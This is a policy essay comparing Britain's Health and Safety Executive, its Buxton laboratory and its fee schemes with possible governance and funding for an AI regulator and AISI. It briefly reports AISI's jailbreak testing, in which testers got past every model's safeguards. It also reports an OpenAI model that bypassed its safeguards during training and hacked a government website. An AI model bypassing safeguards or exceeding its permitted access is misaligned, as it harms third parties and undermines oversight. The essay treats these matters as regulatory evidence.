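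The Robens Committee thought employers and workers had a "greater natural identity of interest" over safety than over most other matters, and saw no legitimate scope for bargaining over it. A. D. Woolf soon attacked this premise in *Robens Report: The Wrong Approach?* (1973), as did Theo Nichols and Pete Armstrong in *Safety or Profit* (1973). Nichols and Armstrong studied accidents in one factory and found that the injured men had broken the company's safety rules to keep production going or to restart it. Robens had blamed apathy for much of the trouble, but these men cared a good deal about output, as their managers wanted them to.

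Steve Tombs and David Whyte later applied the criticism to the HSE. In *A Deadly Consensus* (2010) they argued that the belief in a common interest had helped to justify weak enforcement, since it implied that companies want safety anyway and need advice more than prosecution.

Defenders of the tripartite board can give up the premise that employers and workers have the same interest. If that were true, one good engineer could represent both. They need separate seats because they disagree, and the 1977 regulations look much more like a bargain than the discovery of a common purpose. I think this is enough to answer Woolf. It is a weaker answer to Tombs and Whyte, because a board can agree on excellent rules that too few inspectors then enforce.

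Another weakness is that employers and workers sometimes share an interest in cutting corners. In *5. Safety Committees* (1975), the trade magazine Commercial Motor expected many small haulage firms to ignore the new Act until an official visited, and employees in many of those firms to go along with this or even encourage it. Other road users would have borne part of the risk, but they were not represented on either body.

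### Who would speak for the public?

Most of the people AI puts at risk are in the same position as those other road users. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes sexualised deepfakes of women and girls, profiling that affects Black and minority ethnic prisoners most, and facial recognition in public without consent. Only one of its main examples concerns employees, whom software had flagged for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Biological weapons would endanger people more widely still, and the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, said in October 2026 that AI's potential to transform them was the misuse he gave most weight to, as Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) reported.

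A union has a good claim to represent a warehouse worker whom software reports for being slow, but no special claim to represent people who might die in an epidemic. The HSE's formula works because a minister who wants to hear from organised workers can consult the TUC, and the general public has no equivalent body.

Consumer bodies are the obvious substitute. They receive many complaints and would notice early if chatbots were giving ruinous financial advice, but they know much less about weapons or about models that evade their developers' controls. Equality organisations could speak for the groups that the human rights committee worries about most. Local authorities would have to deal with the consequences of many AI failures, and they are the only candidates that answer to voters. None of these would be enough alone, so an AI board would probably need several public seats, whereas the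 HSE has none.

Companies that deploy AI are the closest equivalent to the ordinary employers that the HSE regulates. A hospital or a bank wants models that work and rules it can afford to follow, and it has a reason to argue with developers that try to pass liability on to it. Deployers would therefore be a useful counterweight to developers, but only on faults that reach them, because they have less reason to care about what happens inside a developer's laboratory before release.

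Insurers are a less obvious choice for the board. They lose money if they underestimate a risk, which is a good qualification for judging one. But an insurer can also protect itself by refusing to cover AI at all, and it has few past claims from which to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

### Can developers have seats without judging their own rules?

The HSE can give board seats to people from business because business spans many industries. Rivers came from oil refining, and most of the codes he considers have nothing to do with refineries. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers. Four of them, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, sent witnesses to the Commons business committee on 13 October 2026. If an AI board had three employers' seats, as the HSE's does, and gave them to frontier developers, three of those four companies would help write their own rules. The fourth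 could complain, with some justice, that its rivals were writing its rules.

The AI companies also disagree about binding rules, so none could speak for the rest. At the hearing, Anthropic's Liam Booth-Smith said rules should be mandatory. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI wanted some binding elements, starting with incident reports. When MPs asked Owen Larter of Google DeepMind directly about a binding framework, he replied that the company's priority was standards. Rob Sherman of Meta pointed to Britain's existing sector regulators.

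A company's support for binding rules in general is also weak evidence of which rules it would vote for. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, criticises a draft American bill that Anthropic had been circulating. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only by persuading a judge that the danger was imminent and that nothing milder would work, and the order would lapse after 45 days. Wiblin thinks this power is designed to be very hard to use. Anthropic might reply that a power to stop a company's main work needs strict limits. Those limits are open to debate, but a board should not let a company subject to the power vote on them.

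A board member with a conflict of interest usually leaves the room, but a member from a frontier developer would have to leave for nearly every important discussion. A milder case has already come up in Parliament. Matt Clifford, who chairs the public research funder ARIA, took a lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep the chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about it in September. In her letter, published by the House of Commons as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asks whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by recusal.

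A better precedent comes from Rivers's own career. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel terminal, he chaired a task force on which industry and regulators worked together. An AI regulator could put developers' engineers on the working groups that draft codes, but leave the vote to a board with no current employees or shareholders of frontier developers. The board could still include people who used to build frontier models, if they had sold their shares. This would lose some of the consent that tripartism is supposed to bring. An American developer that dislikes a code can keep its newest model out of Britain, whereas a builder who dislikes an HSE code still has to build there. I would accept that drawback, because a code that developers had voted through for themselves would not deserve much public trust.

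### What the developers' own staff could add

Employees of the developers know things that no outside expert can, and many of them are worried. Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that she and 1,385 others had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 open letter that asks the American government to pace AI development. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by the blogger thezvi, reports her guess that this was 8–10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers. Even if this signatory's guess is right, about nine in ten colleagues did not sign. Some of them will have disagreed with the letter, and others will have been afraid to sign it.

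A regulator can also learn something useful from a petition, namely that many insiders think the pace is dangerous, but not which test somebody skipped or which safeguard failed. Public testimony often lacks the same details. *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, told New York councillors that the companies "run on a startup mindset". An inspector would want to ask him what had broken and when.

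Former employees told the Commons business committee that commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives can discourage staff from disclosing such details, according to SCL. The committee therefore wants protected channels for whistleblowers. The former employees left over safety, so they are not a random sample of staff. But a regulator with the power to demand documents could check what they said about contracts and share schemes.

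Wang and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, later lost their jobs. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* reported that OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information, allegedly by sharing it with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns, but the three believe that it fired them for safety advocacy and that its stated reasons were pretexts. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. AI staff have no regulator like the HSE to go to. A British factory worker in a similar position has an easier choice, because a safety representative may take a concern to an HSE inspector and the law recognises that as part of the role.

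The government is consulting on changes to whistleblowing law until 8 January 2027. It asks whether to add AI risks to the list of wrongdoing that workers may report, as Howard Kennedy's *Whistleblowing* (2026) explains. The list already includes danger to anybody's health or safety, so a researcher who fears that a model could help to spread a disease may be covered now. Two other changes under consideration might do more to protect workers. Workers who go to a regulator must currently believe that their information is "substantially true", and the government may drop that test. It also asks whether to protect early disclosures to a trade union official, according to Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026).

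However, British law will do little to protect staff in California. An American bill to protect AI whistleblowers has been before Congress since May 2025. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

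Staff would be more useful as safety representatives inside the companies than as members of the board. A British law could let employees at a developer's London office elect representatives with paid time for the role, access to test results and a right to talk to the regulator in confidence. It would have to provide for elections, because the 1977 regulations apply only where the employer recognises a union. Staff would be an odd choice to represent those at risk on the board. Unlike a foundry worker who asks for a guard on a machine to protect his own hands, an AI researcher is in no more danger from a model than anyone else, and she may own shares that rise when it is released.

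Unions have so far concentrated on AI in the workplace. The TUC's draft Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill of 2024 would make employers assess the risks of AI systems that take important decisions about staff, and consult workers about them. This would give workers a role closer to that of the safety committee than to that of the Commission. The ten weaknesses listed in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) do not include who should govern the proposed regulator, so the choice of which interests to represent is still open. Whichever groups Parliament chooses, it could avoid a repeat of 2016 by giving named organisations the right to nominate members and requiring the minister to choose from their nominees.

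## What does the HSE's laboratory do, and does Britain already have one for AI?

The HSE employs scientists who can measure stone dust and solvents, so its board can approve a code on either even if no board member could do the measuring. Many of these scientists work at its Science and Research Centre, which has about 550 acres of hillside at Harpur Hill, near Buxton in Derbyshire. Britain has no AI regulator, but since 2023 it has had something like a regulator's laboratory in AISI. The two laboratories differ most in how they obtain what they study.

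### From coal dust to slippery floors

The laboratory is older than the HSE. In 1911 the government opened an experimental station at Eskmeals, on the Cumberland coast, to study why explosions travelled so far through coal mines. Coal dust was carrying the flame, and researchers showed that enough powdered stone spread over the dust would stop the explosion. By the early 1920s the law required mine owners to spread the stone. In the same decade the Safety in Mines Research Board took over Harpur Hill, which had room for bigger explosions and few people living nearby.

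The mines researchers joined the HSE in the 1970s and began studying dangers in other industries too. After a fire at King's Cross Underground station killed 31 people in 1987, they burned a one-third-scale model of the wooden escalator. A computer simulation had predicted that the flames would lie flat in the escalator's trench and then shoot up into the ticket hall. Some fire experts doubted this until the model burned as predicted.

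In 1995 the laboratory became an agency, the Health and Safety Laboratory, with its own chief executive and accounts. The HSE still owned it and gave it most of its work. The agency later closed its Sheffield site and moved all its staff to Buxton. The HSE has since absorbed the laboratory under its present name.

The centre now has several hundred staff, including engineers, chemists, doctors and psychologists. It has ranges for fires and explosions, a track for crash tests, and laboratories that test urine samples to find out whether someone who sprays paint has been breathing in harmful chemicals. It also tests the grip of shoes by having a volunteer in a safety harness walk on a slippery ramp, which is made steeper until he slips. Manufacturers pay for this test because a good result earns their shoes a star rating that they can advertise. Companies and other government departments also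 buy training and consultancy and help fund joint research projects, though the HSE is still the main customer.

### What the scientists added at Buncefield

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a tank with petrol at the Buncefield fuel depot in Hertfordshire. The tank's gauge stuck, so the level shown in the control room stopped rising. A separate switch should have shut off the supply when the tank was too full, but it failed. Petrol overflowed for more than 20 minutes, and at about six the next morning the vapour exploded. The blast injured 43 people but killed nobody, probably because it was a Sunday and the offices next door were almost empty.

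Investigators could explain the overflow by fairly ordinary methods. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. The switch had a test lever, which a padlock was supposed to hold in its working position, but nobody had fitted the padlock because the people who installed and used the switch did not understand what it was for. The HSE warned other depots about such switches in the summer of 2006, long before the investigation ended.

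The explosion itself was much harder to explain. Engineers had expected petrol from an overfilled tank to form a pool at its foot, and they did not think petrol vapour could explode so violently in the open air. Scientists at Buxton built a mock-up of part of the tank and ran liquid over its edge. The liquid hit a stiffening ring partway down the wall and broke into droplets, which mixed with air as they fell, so far more of it evaporated than would have from a pool. The scientists then modelled how the vapour would spread and compared the result with security-camera footage of a white mist moving across the site.

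Shell engineers worked with the laboratory on the overflow, and a group of outside specialists concluded that trees and undergrowth along a nearby lane had probably sped up the flame.

The findings led the HSE to tighten its advice to councils on building near large petrol depots. They also led the task force that Ken Rivers chaired, and the group that followed it, to set standards for stopping an overflow automatically, with equipment that does not rely on the ordinary gauge. Parliament did not have to pass a new Act, because the standards made clear what the companies' general duty required. In 2010 a judge fined five companies, including the maker of the switch.

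Consultants could have done much of this work, but having its own laboratory let the HSE start at once and check what the industry told it. Those checks mattered because many of the people who knew most about petrol tanks worked for oil companies, some of which had a strong interest in the findings. The HSE also kept the expertise afterwards, which matters for an accident so rare that a consultancy might never be asked about it again.

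### Selling services to companies the HSE regulates

If a chemical company paid Buxton to test a valve, and the valve failed a year later and killed someone, the HSE would have to investigate a death in which its own scientists might have made a mistake. The company's lawyers would raise this in court. Paid work can also tempt a laboratory to please its customers. And a company might hesitate to send in a representative sample if it feared that doing so would lead to an inspection.

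The safeguards are mostly procedural. Testing laboratories accredited to the international standard must identify threats to their impartiality and deal with them, which can mean turning work away. A customer with a good test result can still face enforcement. Public funding probably protects impartiality better than any of these procedures, because a laboratory that gets most of its work from the HSE can afford to lose a customer who wanted a different answer.

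Buxton's scientists also face a conflict of interest, because they give expert evidence in prosecutions that their own employer brings. In England and Wales, an expert's duty to give the court an objective opinion overrides any duty to whoever pays them, and the defence can call its own expert. These safeguards work fairly well when both sides can examine the same physical evidence, such as a broken switch, but they would work less well for an AI model if only Buxton's scientists and the defendant's employees understood it.

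AISI doesn't have Buxton's commercial problem, since it tests models without charge. But the government has been less cautious with another laboratory. Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI* reports that, shortly before the October 2026 Budget, the government announced an AI biosecurity laboratory with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the two companies could supply two-thirds of the money. This may be a good arrangement for developing medical treatments, which is the purpose officials gave, but it would be a bad one if ministers later asked the same laboratory whether its donors' models could help someone make a pathogen.

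### What AISI is

The government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It renamed the institute in February 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out a focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime that excluded bias and freedom of speech. By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

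Part of this work is attacking a model's safeguards. Testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way to make a model ignore its safety rules. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which summarises two years of tests, says the time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. But the testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. The time needed is a useful measurement, much like the angle at which a shoe slips on the ramp. But a developer can't tell from it how many hours are enough, and the institute did not intend its report to make policy recommendations.

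AISI is well funded for a body of its kind. A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint in September 2026 put its annual budget at about £66 million and its technical staff at more than 100, many of whom took a pay cut to join from AI companies. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that AISI's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year. The government then promised AISI an additional £120 million, almost two years' spending at the existing rate, in the Budget of 28 October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

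Britain has committed much more money to AI scientists than to AI enforcement. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) compared £400 million for AISI up to the end of the decade with £10 million to help existing regulators build their skills.

### Access by invitation

An HSE inspector can take a suspect switch away for examination without the owner's consent, but AISI can study an unreleased model only if the developer shares it. Computer Weekly reported that this worried MPs as early as 2024, when the Commons science committee heard suggestions that the institute had been unable to get some models before release.

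The weakness became more obvious in September 2026. Politico, relying on anonymous sources, reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the American government had tested them. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which AISI said Anthropic had made clear, when it released Mythos 5.1, that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

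On 12 October Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not name all of them. The Indian Express noted that ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely, so the gap may have been limited to one model. Asked about it, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

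An Act of Parliament would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give a developer that wanted British customers a reason to cooperate. But if the American government forbade the developer to share the model, British customers would have to wait for it. The Act also would not cover models that a company used only inside its American offices.

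### The two laboratories compared

| Function | HSE's laboratory | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Hazards at work of almost every kind | Dangerous abilities of advanced models, and safeguards against them |
| Testing | Equipment, materials and samples, including items that inspectors take by law | Models that developers agree to share |
| Incident forensics | Examines wreckage and reconstructs accidents for HSE investigations | No legal right to the developer's evidence |
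| Standards | Supplies evidence for HSE codes and guidance | Preparing proposals for international standards |
| Expert evidence in court | Supports HSE prosecutions | No AI regulator exists to bring a prosecution |

AISI most resembles Buxton in its research and testing. Standards are becoming a larger part of its work. The Treasury said the extra £120 million was for developing them, and 10 Downing Street has promised that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. In the same announcement, Downing Street offered the institute's testing to companies and other countries. The standards could be useful, but for now a company that ignored them would not be breaking the law.

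The gap is widest after an incident. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. To study this as Buxton studied the overflow, AISI would need the model as it was at that stage of training, its instructions, the tools it could use and a full record of what it did. It could then rerun the model under the same conditions, perhaps hundreds of times, and change one condition at a time to find out which mattered. This could be easier than rebuilding a petrol tank, but the developer holds most of the evidence and might overwrite some of it in the ordinary course of work before anyone asked for it.

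A British AI law would need to require developers to preserve the model and its records after a serious incident. Otherwise, even a good laboratory would have to rely on the developer's account of what happened.

### Should AISI become the regulator?

ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator that would license frontier developers and enforce safety rules. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025) argues that the institute's technical expertise makes it well placed for the job. The Mint columnist questions the point of monitoring a dangerous technology without the power to stop it. She adds that a government body has no commercial conflict of interest, and that with more authority AISI could offer a clearer route from testing to enforcement.

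The HSE's record partly supports them. Its warning about the switches went out within months because the people who understood the fault and the people who could act on it worked for the same organisation, or nearly so, as the laboratory was still an agency with its own management in 2006. Companies also still pay for Buxton's services, even though it is now part of the same body as the enforcers.

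Several other proposals would keep AISI and the regulator apart. The Tony Blair Institute's paper recommends making AISI an independent body in law, without regulatory powers, because becoming a regulator would threaten its position as a trusted technical adviser. It compares AISI to the National Physical Laboratory, which is respected for its measurements and does not regulate. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that a separate laboratory can work. The paper does not establish that a combined one would lose trust, and it was written with help from industry, which might prefer a laboratory that can't issue fines.

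The candour argument is more persuasive. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, accepts that developers might tell AISI less if a regulator could use their disclosures against them. He proposes separate bodies with strict limits on the information that passes between them. He points out that AISI already keeps companies' secrets from the competition and communications regulators, and says financial services solved a similar problem decades ago, though he doesn't explain how.

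Companies do pay for Buxton's services, but that only partly answers this worry. A shoe manufacturer reveals very little by sending in a boot for testing, and an inspector can visit its factory anyway. A frontier developer, by contrast, may be showing AISI its most valuable secret months before release, and can stop if it regrets sharing it. The worry would be especially strong under the LabourList proposal, which would have AISI enforce a ban on superintelligence. Some of the companies whose models AISI tests say they aim to build it.

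But companies may stop being candid under the present arrangements too. Ritchie also argues that AISI's warnings could expose a company to negligence claims, since it could no longer claim it did not know of the danger. As models become more dangerous, companies may have less reason to share them with AISI. If he is right, avoiding regulation to protect a voluntary arrangement would only delay the loss of candour.

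The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee favours separation mainly because it sees the jobs as different, and its report says that AISI "is not a regulator". AISI said in its early days that it would neither designate any system "safe" nor take responsibility for release decisions, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. There is good reason for that reluctance, because scientists who have approved a model have something to lose if they later find a fault in it, and a body that both tests and approves models might be slow to admit a mistake.

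The committee's plan is hard to reconcile with Ritchie's strict limits on sharing information. If AISI found that a model gave real help with a biological weapon but could not tell the regulator, the regulator might allow a release that government scientists knew to be dangerous. A sensible rule would keep ordinary test results and trade secrets confidential but require AISI to report serious dangers to the regulator. Developers would lose some confidence in AISI, but the government would probably struggle to defend any other rule after a disaster.

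AISI would also have to become more answerable to Parliament if it took on a regulator's powers. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed almost two months later. This is only one episode, but MPs would be much less patient with a body that could halt a company's main business. AISI's current focus also would not suit every proposal for a regulator. The human rights committee wants an oversight body, and much of that body's work would concern discrimination, which AISI was told not to focus on.

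The government has not chosen between these models. It agreed to put the institute on a statutory footing in an earlier response to MPs (summarised in Radmore, *Government responds on governance of AI*), but it has not done so. When a peer asked in October 2025 whether AISI would gain binding regulatory functions, the minister described its work as scientific research and said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that he would look at regulation to require testing before release if it became necessary (ITPro, *Reports*). A month later, in a letter to the business committee, Narayan (2026) said only that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

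The Health and Safety Laboratory of 1995 suggests a compromise. AISI could keep its own director and budget and publish its own findings, but a statute would require it to carry out tests and investigations for the regulator. The regulator would make the decisions and use its legal powers to obtain the evidence. It would still need some scientists of its own to tell when AISI was wrong, and would compete with AISI to hire them.

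## Who pays for the HSE, and could AI companies be charged the same way?

An AI regulator would need money every year for scientists, whether it borrowed them from AISI or hired its own. Taxpayers provide most of the HSE's money, and the companies it regulates provide most of the rest. Some of those companies pay because an inspector has caught them breaking the law, and others because their work is dangerous, even if they do it perfectly. An AI regulator could raise far more by charging companies for doing dangerous work than for breaking the law.

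### Where the HSE's money comes from

In the year to March 2025 the HSE received £206 million from the Department for Work and Pensions and £126 million from other sources.

| Source | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Government grant | 206.0 | 62% |
| Charges for approvals and for regulating hazardous industries | 76.8 | 23% |
| Fee for Intervention | 17.2 | 5% |
| Commercial research, testing and training | 13.6 | 4% |
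| Rent from tenants in its buildings | 11.5 | 3% |
| Costs that courts ordered defendants to pay | 2.0 | 1% |
| Other | 5.1 | 2% |

The HSE's *Executive summary* (2025) puts its spending at £310 million. The table's total is higher, mainly because the grant also paid for new equipment and for the debt on the HSE's privately financed buildings.

Fee for Intervention, the charge for breaking the law, is the HSE's best-known way of raising money, but it brings in only about a twentieth of the total. Charges for approvals and hazardous industries bring in more than four times as much. The biggest of these in 2024/25 were for building safety (£20.7 million), pesticides and biocides (£20.5 million), offshore oil and gas (£17.9 million) and major hazards such as chemical works (£8.9 million). The HSE has since lost the building safety money, because the Building Safety Regulator is now a separate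 body.

Buxton's commercial work also earns less than its variety suggests. Research for outside customers brought in £5.7 million, training £3.5 million and standard tests £2.8 million. The HSE earned almost as much from rent as from all this work, but the rental income is insecure. The future rent its tenants had committed to pay fell from £13.4 million to £5.4 million in a year.

The government grant fell by almost half in cash terms during the 2010s. The HSE says it has saved more than £100 million since 2010/11 and has tried to make those who create risks pay the cost of regulating them. The grant has since recovered, to £216 million in 2023/24 and £206 million the following year, but the HSE also has more to do, having taken over chemicals work from the European Union and set up the building regulator. Its total staff grew from 2,785 in March 2023 to 2,986 two years later, while its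 inspectors and other visiting staff fell from 1,004 to 975. Most of the extra people were specialists of other kinds.

### How Fee for Intervention works

The HSE's cost-recovery scheme began in October 2012, when its government grant was falling. The Health and Safety and Nuclear (Fees) Regulations 2022 now require the HSE to recover its costs from companies in material breach, so inspectors cannot choose to waive the charge.

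If an inspector finds nothing wrong during an ordinary visit or investigation, or only something minor enough to deal with by a word of advice, the company pays nothing. A breach becomes "material" when the inspector thinks it serious enough to notify the company in writing. The inspector can use a letter or a formal notice, and must say which law the company has broken and give reasons.

The HSE then counts the hours its staff spend on the breach. These include the original inspection, writing the notice, any specialist help, and checking that the company has put things right. The HSE has charged £188 an hour since 1 April 2026.

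Suppose an inspector visits a joinery workshop and finds a circular saw with no guard.

| Work | Hours | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| The visit | 3 | £564 |
| Writing the notice and letter | 2 | £376 |
| Checking the company's reply | 1.5 | £282 |
| Return visit | 2 | £376 |
| Total | 8.5 | £1,598 |

If the saw had been guarded, taxpayers would have paid for the three-hour visit. The inspector's opinion about the guard therefore determines who pays for work the inspector has already done. An investigation after a serious accident can take much longer, and a 200-hour one would cost the company £37,600.

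A company that objects to the invoice can query it without charge. If it does not accept the answer, it can take the dispute to a panel independent of the HSE, made up of a lawyer and two people with practical experience of managing safety. A company that loses must also pay for the HSE's time on the dispute, so the joiner would probably pay the £1,598 rather than contest it.

The councils that inspect most offices cannot charge employers under this scheme. A frontier developer with an office in London would therefore probably not be billed for an inspection there, even if the inspector found a serious breach.

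The HSE does not always collect what it charges. In 2024/25 it waived or abandoned 1,368 claims of all kinds, worth £1.7 million, including debts owed by companies that had gone into liquidation or administration. At the end of that year, it was owed £18.7 million in debts more than six months old.

### Did the charge change how inspectors behave?

The danger is that a regulator short of money will find more breaches. Martin Temple, who chaired the manufacturers' organisation EEF, raised this in a review of the HSE for the government, published in January 2014. He worried that tying the HSE's funding to finding fault had damaged its reputation for impartiality. He wanted the government to phase the scheme out unless it could break the link or show that the benefits outweighed the harm.

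Later that year an independent panel judged the scheme more favourably. It found no evidence that the scheme had influenced enforcement decisions, and saw no workable alternative that would shift the cost to companies that break the law. Ministers kept the scheme. Temple became the HSE's chair in 2016, and the charge was still in place when his term ended.

Temple and the panel could both be right. Inspectors may have gone on making the same decisions while companies trusted them less. A manager who used to ring the HSE for advice about a machine might stop if he thought the call could lead to a visit and an invoice. This wouldn't appear in enforcement records, because the HSE has no record of calls that managers decide not to make.

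The evidence about inspectors' behaviour is also thin. The HSE introduced the charge everywhere at once, so none of its inspectors carried on without it. The closest comparison group is local authority inspectors. If HSE inspectors had begun to send more letters and notices per visit after 2012, and council inspectors had not, that would be a reason to suspect that the money had influenced them. It would not be conclusive, because the shops that councils inspect have different hazards from the foundries that the HSE inspects, and councils were cutting back their inspections in the same period.

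The accounts suggest that the HSE does not run the scheme for profit. In 2024/25 the scheme cost £17.3 million to run and brought in £17.2 million, and it also made a small loss the year before. The HSE (2026) sets its rates to recover costs in full, and a minister approves them. In April the rate rose only from £183 to £188.

But an organisation can want income without making a profit. At the HSE's average staff cost, £17.2 million would employ about 250 people, and managers might be reluctant to lose them. Income from the scheme rose by 12 per cent in 2024/25, although the number of inspectors hardly changed. Stricter enforcement could be the reason, but a higher hourly rate and longer investigations would also have raised income.

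A clearer fault was that a panel of two HSE officials and one outsider had the final say on disputed charges. OCS Group, which provides services such as cleaning and security, disputed a charge and then challenged this process in court, arguing that the HSE was acting as prosecutor, judge and jury. The High Court allowed the claim to go ahead. Before the full hearing, the HSE agreed to make the process independent, so no court decided whether the old one was lawful. The present panels took over in September 2017.

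The case mattered to other companies because they can appeal against a formal notice but not against a letter that records a breach. For many, disputing the fee is the only way to argue that they did nothing wrong. An AI regulator would need an independent panel to hear these disputes from its first day. A frontier developer might not care about the bill, but it would care a great deal about a public body's written opinion that it had broken safety law, and it could afford to contest that opinion for years.

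### Charges that do not depend on a breach

The HSE charges some companies for its time even if they have done nothing wrong. Most of them work in industries with "permissioning", where hazardous work needs a licence, an accepted safety case or some other official step. The hourly rates are mostly higher than for Fee for Intervention. A chemical works operator under the major hazards regulations, known as COMAH, pays £218 an hour, and an offshore installation operator pays £332. At those rates, the joiner's 8.5 hours would cost £1,853 and £2,822 respectively.

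Inspectors in these industries have no financial reason to find fault, because the company pays for the same hours either way. The company might still suspect them of working slowly. The HSE publishes fee estimates for some applications to approve biocides, which at least gives the applicant grounds to complain if the bill is much larger.

The HSE uses fixed fees and levies as well as hourly rates. An employer pays £27 to apply to register work with ionising radiation. If the work is dangerous enough to need the HSE's consent, the employer pays £234 an hour for the assessment and inspection. Pesticide manufacturers and importers pay for each product to be evaluated, and there is also an annual charge on sales. An AI regulator could charge companies in any of these ways.

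A regulator that charges by the hour loses income when its specialists leave, while many of its other costs stay the same. In 2024/25 the HSE's COMAH scheme brought in £8.9 million but cost £10.1 million. The HSE blames staff turnover, which left it with fewer people than planned and with trainees in place of some experienced staff. An AI regulator funded by hourly fees could have the same problem, because AI companies could offer its best engineers several times their salaries.

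Charging schemes for industries other than chemical works lost money too. The HSE's six largest schemes together cost £96.9 million in 2024/25 and brought in £91.0 million. Taxpayers covered the £5.9 million difference, although every scheme is officially meant to break even.

### How many hours would it take to pay for AISI?

AISI's budget of about £66 million a year, before the extra money announced in October, is a reasonable guide to what the scientific side of an AI regulator might cost. At £188 an hour, the regulator would have to charge for about 351,000 hours to raise that sum. The HSE's entire income from Fee for Intervention equals about 91,000 hours at that rate, and it comes from workplaces all over Great Britain.

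If an official can charge for 1,500 hours a year, 351,000 hours would keep 234 officials busy. That would be nearly 60 officials working full time on breaches by each of the four developers that gave evidence to MPs in October. By comparison, AISI has just over 100 technical staff in total.

The HSE's hourly rates would also be too low. Its charges are based on its costs, and AI testing is expensive because it needs highly paid staff and a lot of computing. If 100 technical staff each charged for 1,500 hours, they would have to charge £440 an hour to raise £66 million. This is more than twice the current Fee for Intervention rate and a third more than the offshore rate.

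The developers could easily afford it. AISI's whole budget of £66 million would be a third of one per cent of revenue for a company taking in £20 billion a year, and the largest developers now take in more than that. The difficulty is finding a fair and dependable reason to charge them.

### Why a charge for breaches would fail

The HSE's income from breaches is fairly steady because it regulates so many workplaces. If it found an average of 5,000 chargeable breaches a year, and they happened independently of each other, the number would typically vary by about 70, or 1.4 per cent. An AI regulator might find an average of four a year, in which case the number would typically vary by two, or half the average, and in about one year in four it would find two or fewer. Differences in the size of investigations would make its income even less predictable.

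The sums would also be small. Suppose a serious breach at a frontier developer took 3,000 hours to investigate. At £440 an hour, the bill would be £1.3 million, and four such bills would cover less than a tenth of AISI's budget. The regulator could not plan its budget around this income, and would have to lay off investigators after a safe year, when it should be keeping them ready for the next accident.

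A worse problem is that most of the useful work would earn nothing under a breach-based scheme. AISI spends much of its time testing models before anyone has shown that a developer did something wrong. If it tested a model for three months, it would be paid only if the safeguards were bad enough to break the law, even though finding adequate safeguards would be good news for the public. Temple's worry about funding and fault would be much more serious here than it was at the HSE, where Fee for Intervention provides a twentieth of the income.

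Charging for breaches would give developers another reason to be less candid with AISI, because every bill would come with a formal finding that they had broken the law.

Charging after a breach can still be justified, as long as the regulator does not depend on the money. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers because its developer ignored known warnings, British taxpayers should not have to pay for the investigation. Once an independent panel or a court had confirmed the breach, the regulator could bill the developer and pass the money to the Treasury, which already receives the fines in HSE cases. The regulator would then have no financial reason to look for faults that were not there.

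### Hourly fees, a levy or taxes?

An hourly fee for assessment would most closely match how the HSE charges chemical works. The developer would pay for the time the regulator spent on its model, whatever the result. AISI tested more than 30 models in its first two years, or about 15 a year. If each assessment took 5,000 hours at £440 an hour, the developer would pay £2.2 million, and 15 assessments would raise £33 million a year, half of AISI's budget. The 5,000 hours are a guess, and the total would also depend on how many models companies released.

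The fee would work only if assessment were compulsory. A developer that now lets AISI test its models free of charge would have little reason to continue if each assessment cost £2.2 million. The fee would also have to depend on how dangerous the model is, because OpenAI could easily afford it but it could bankrupt a start-up. One solution, based on the radiation scheme, would be to charge companies a token sum to register ordinary models and an hourly rate only for those capable enough to need a full assessment.

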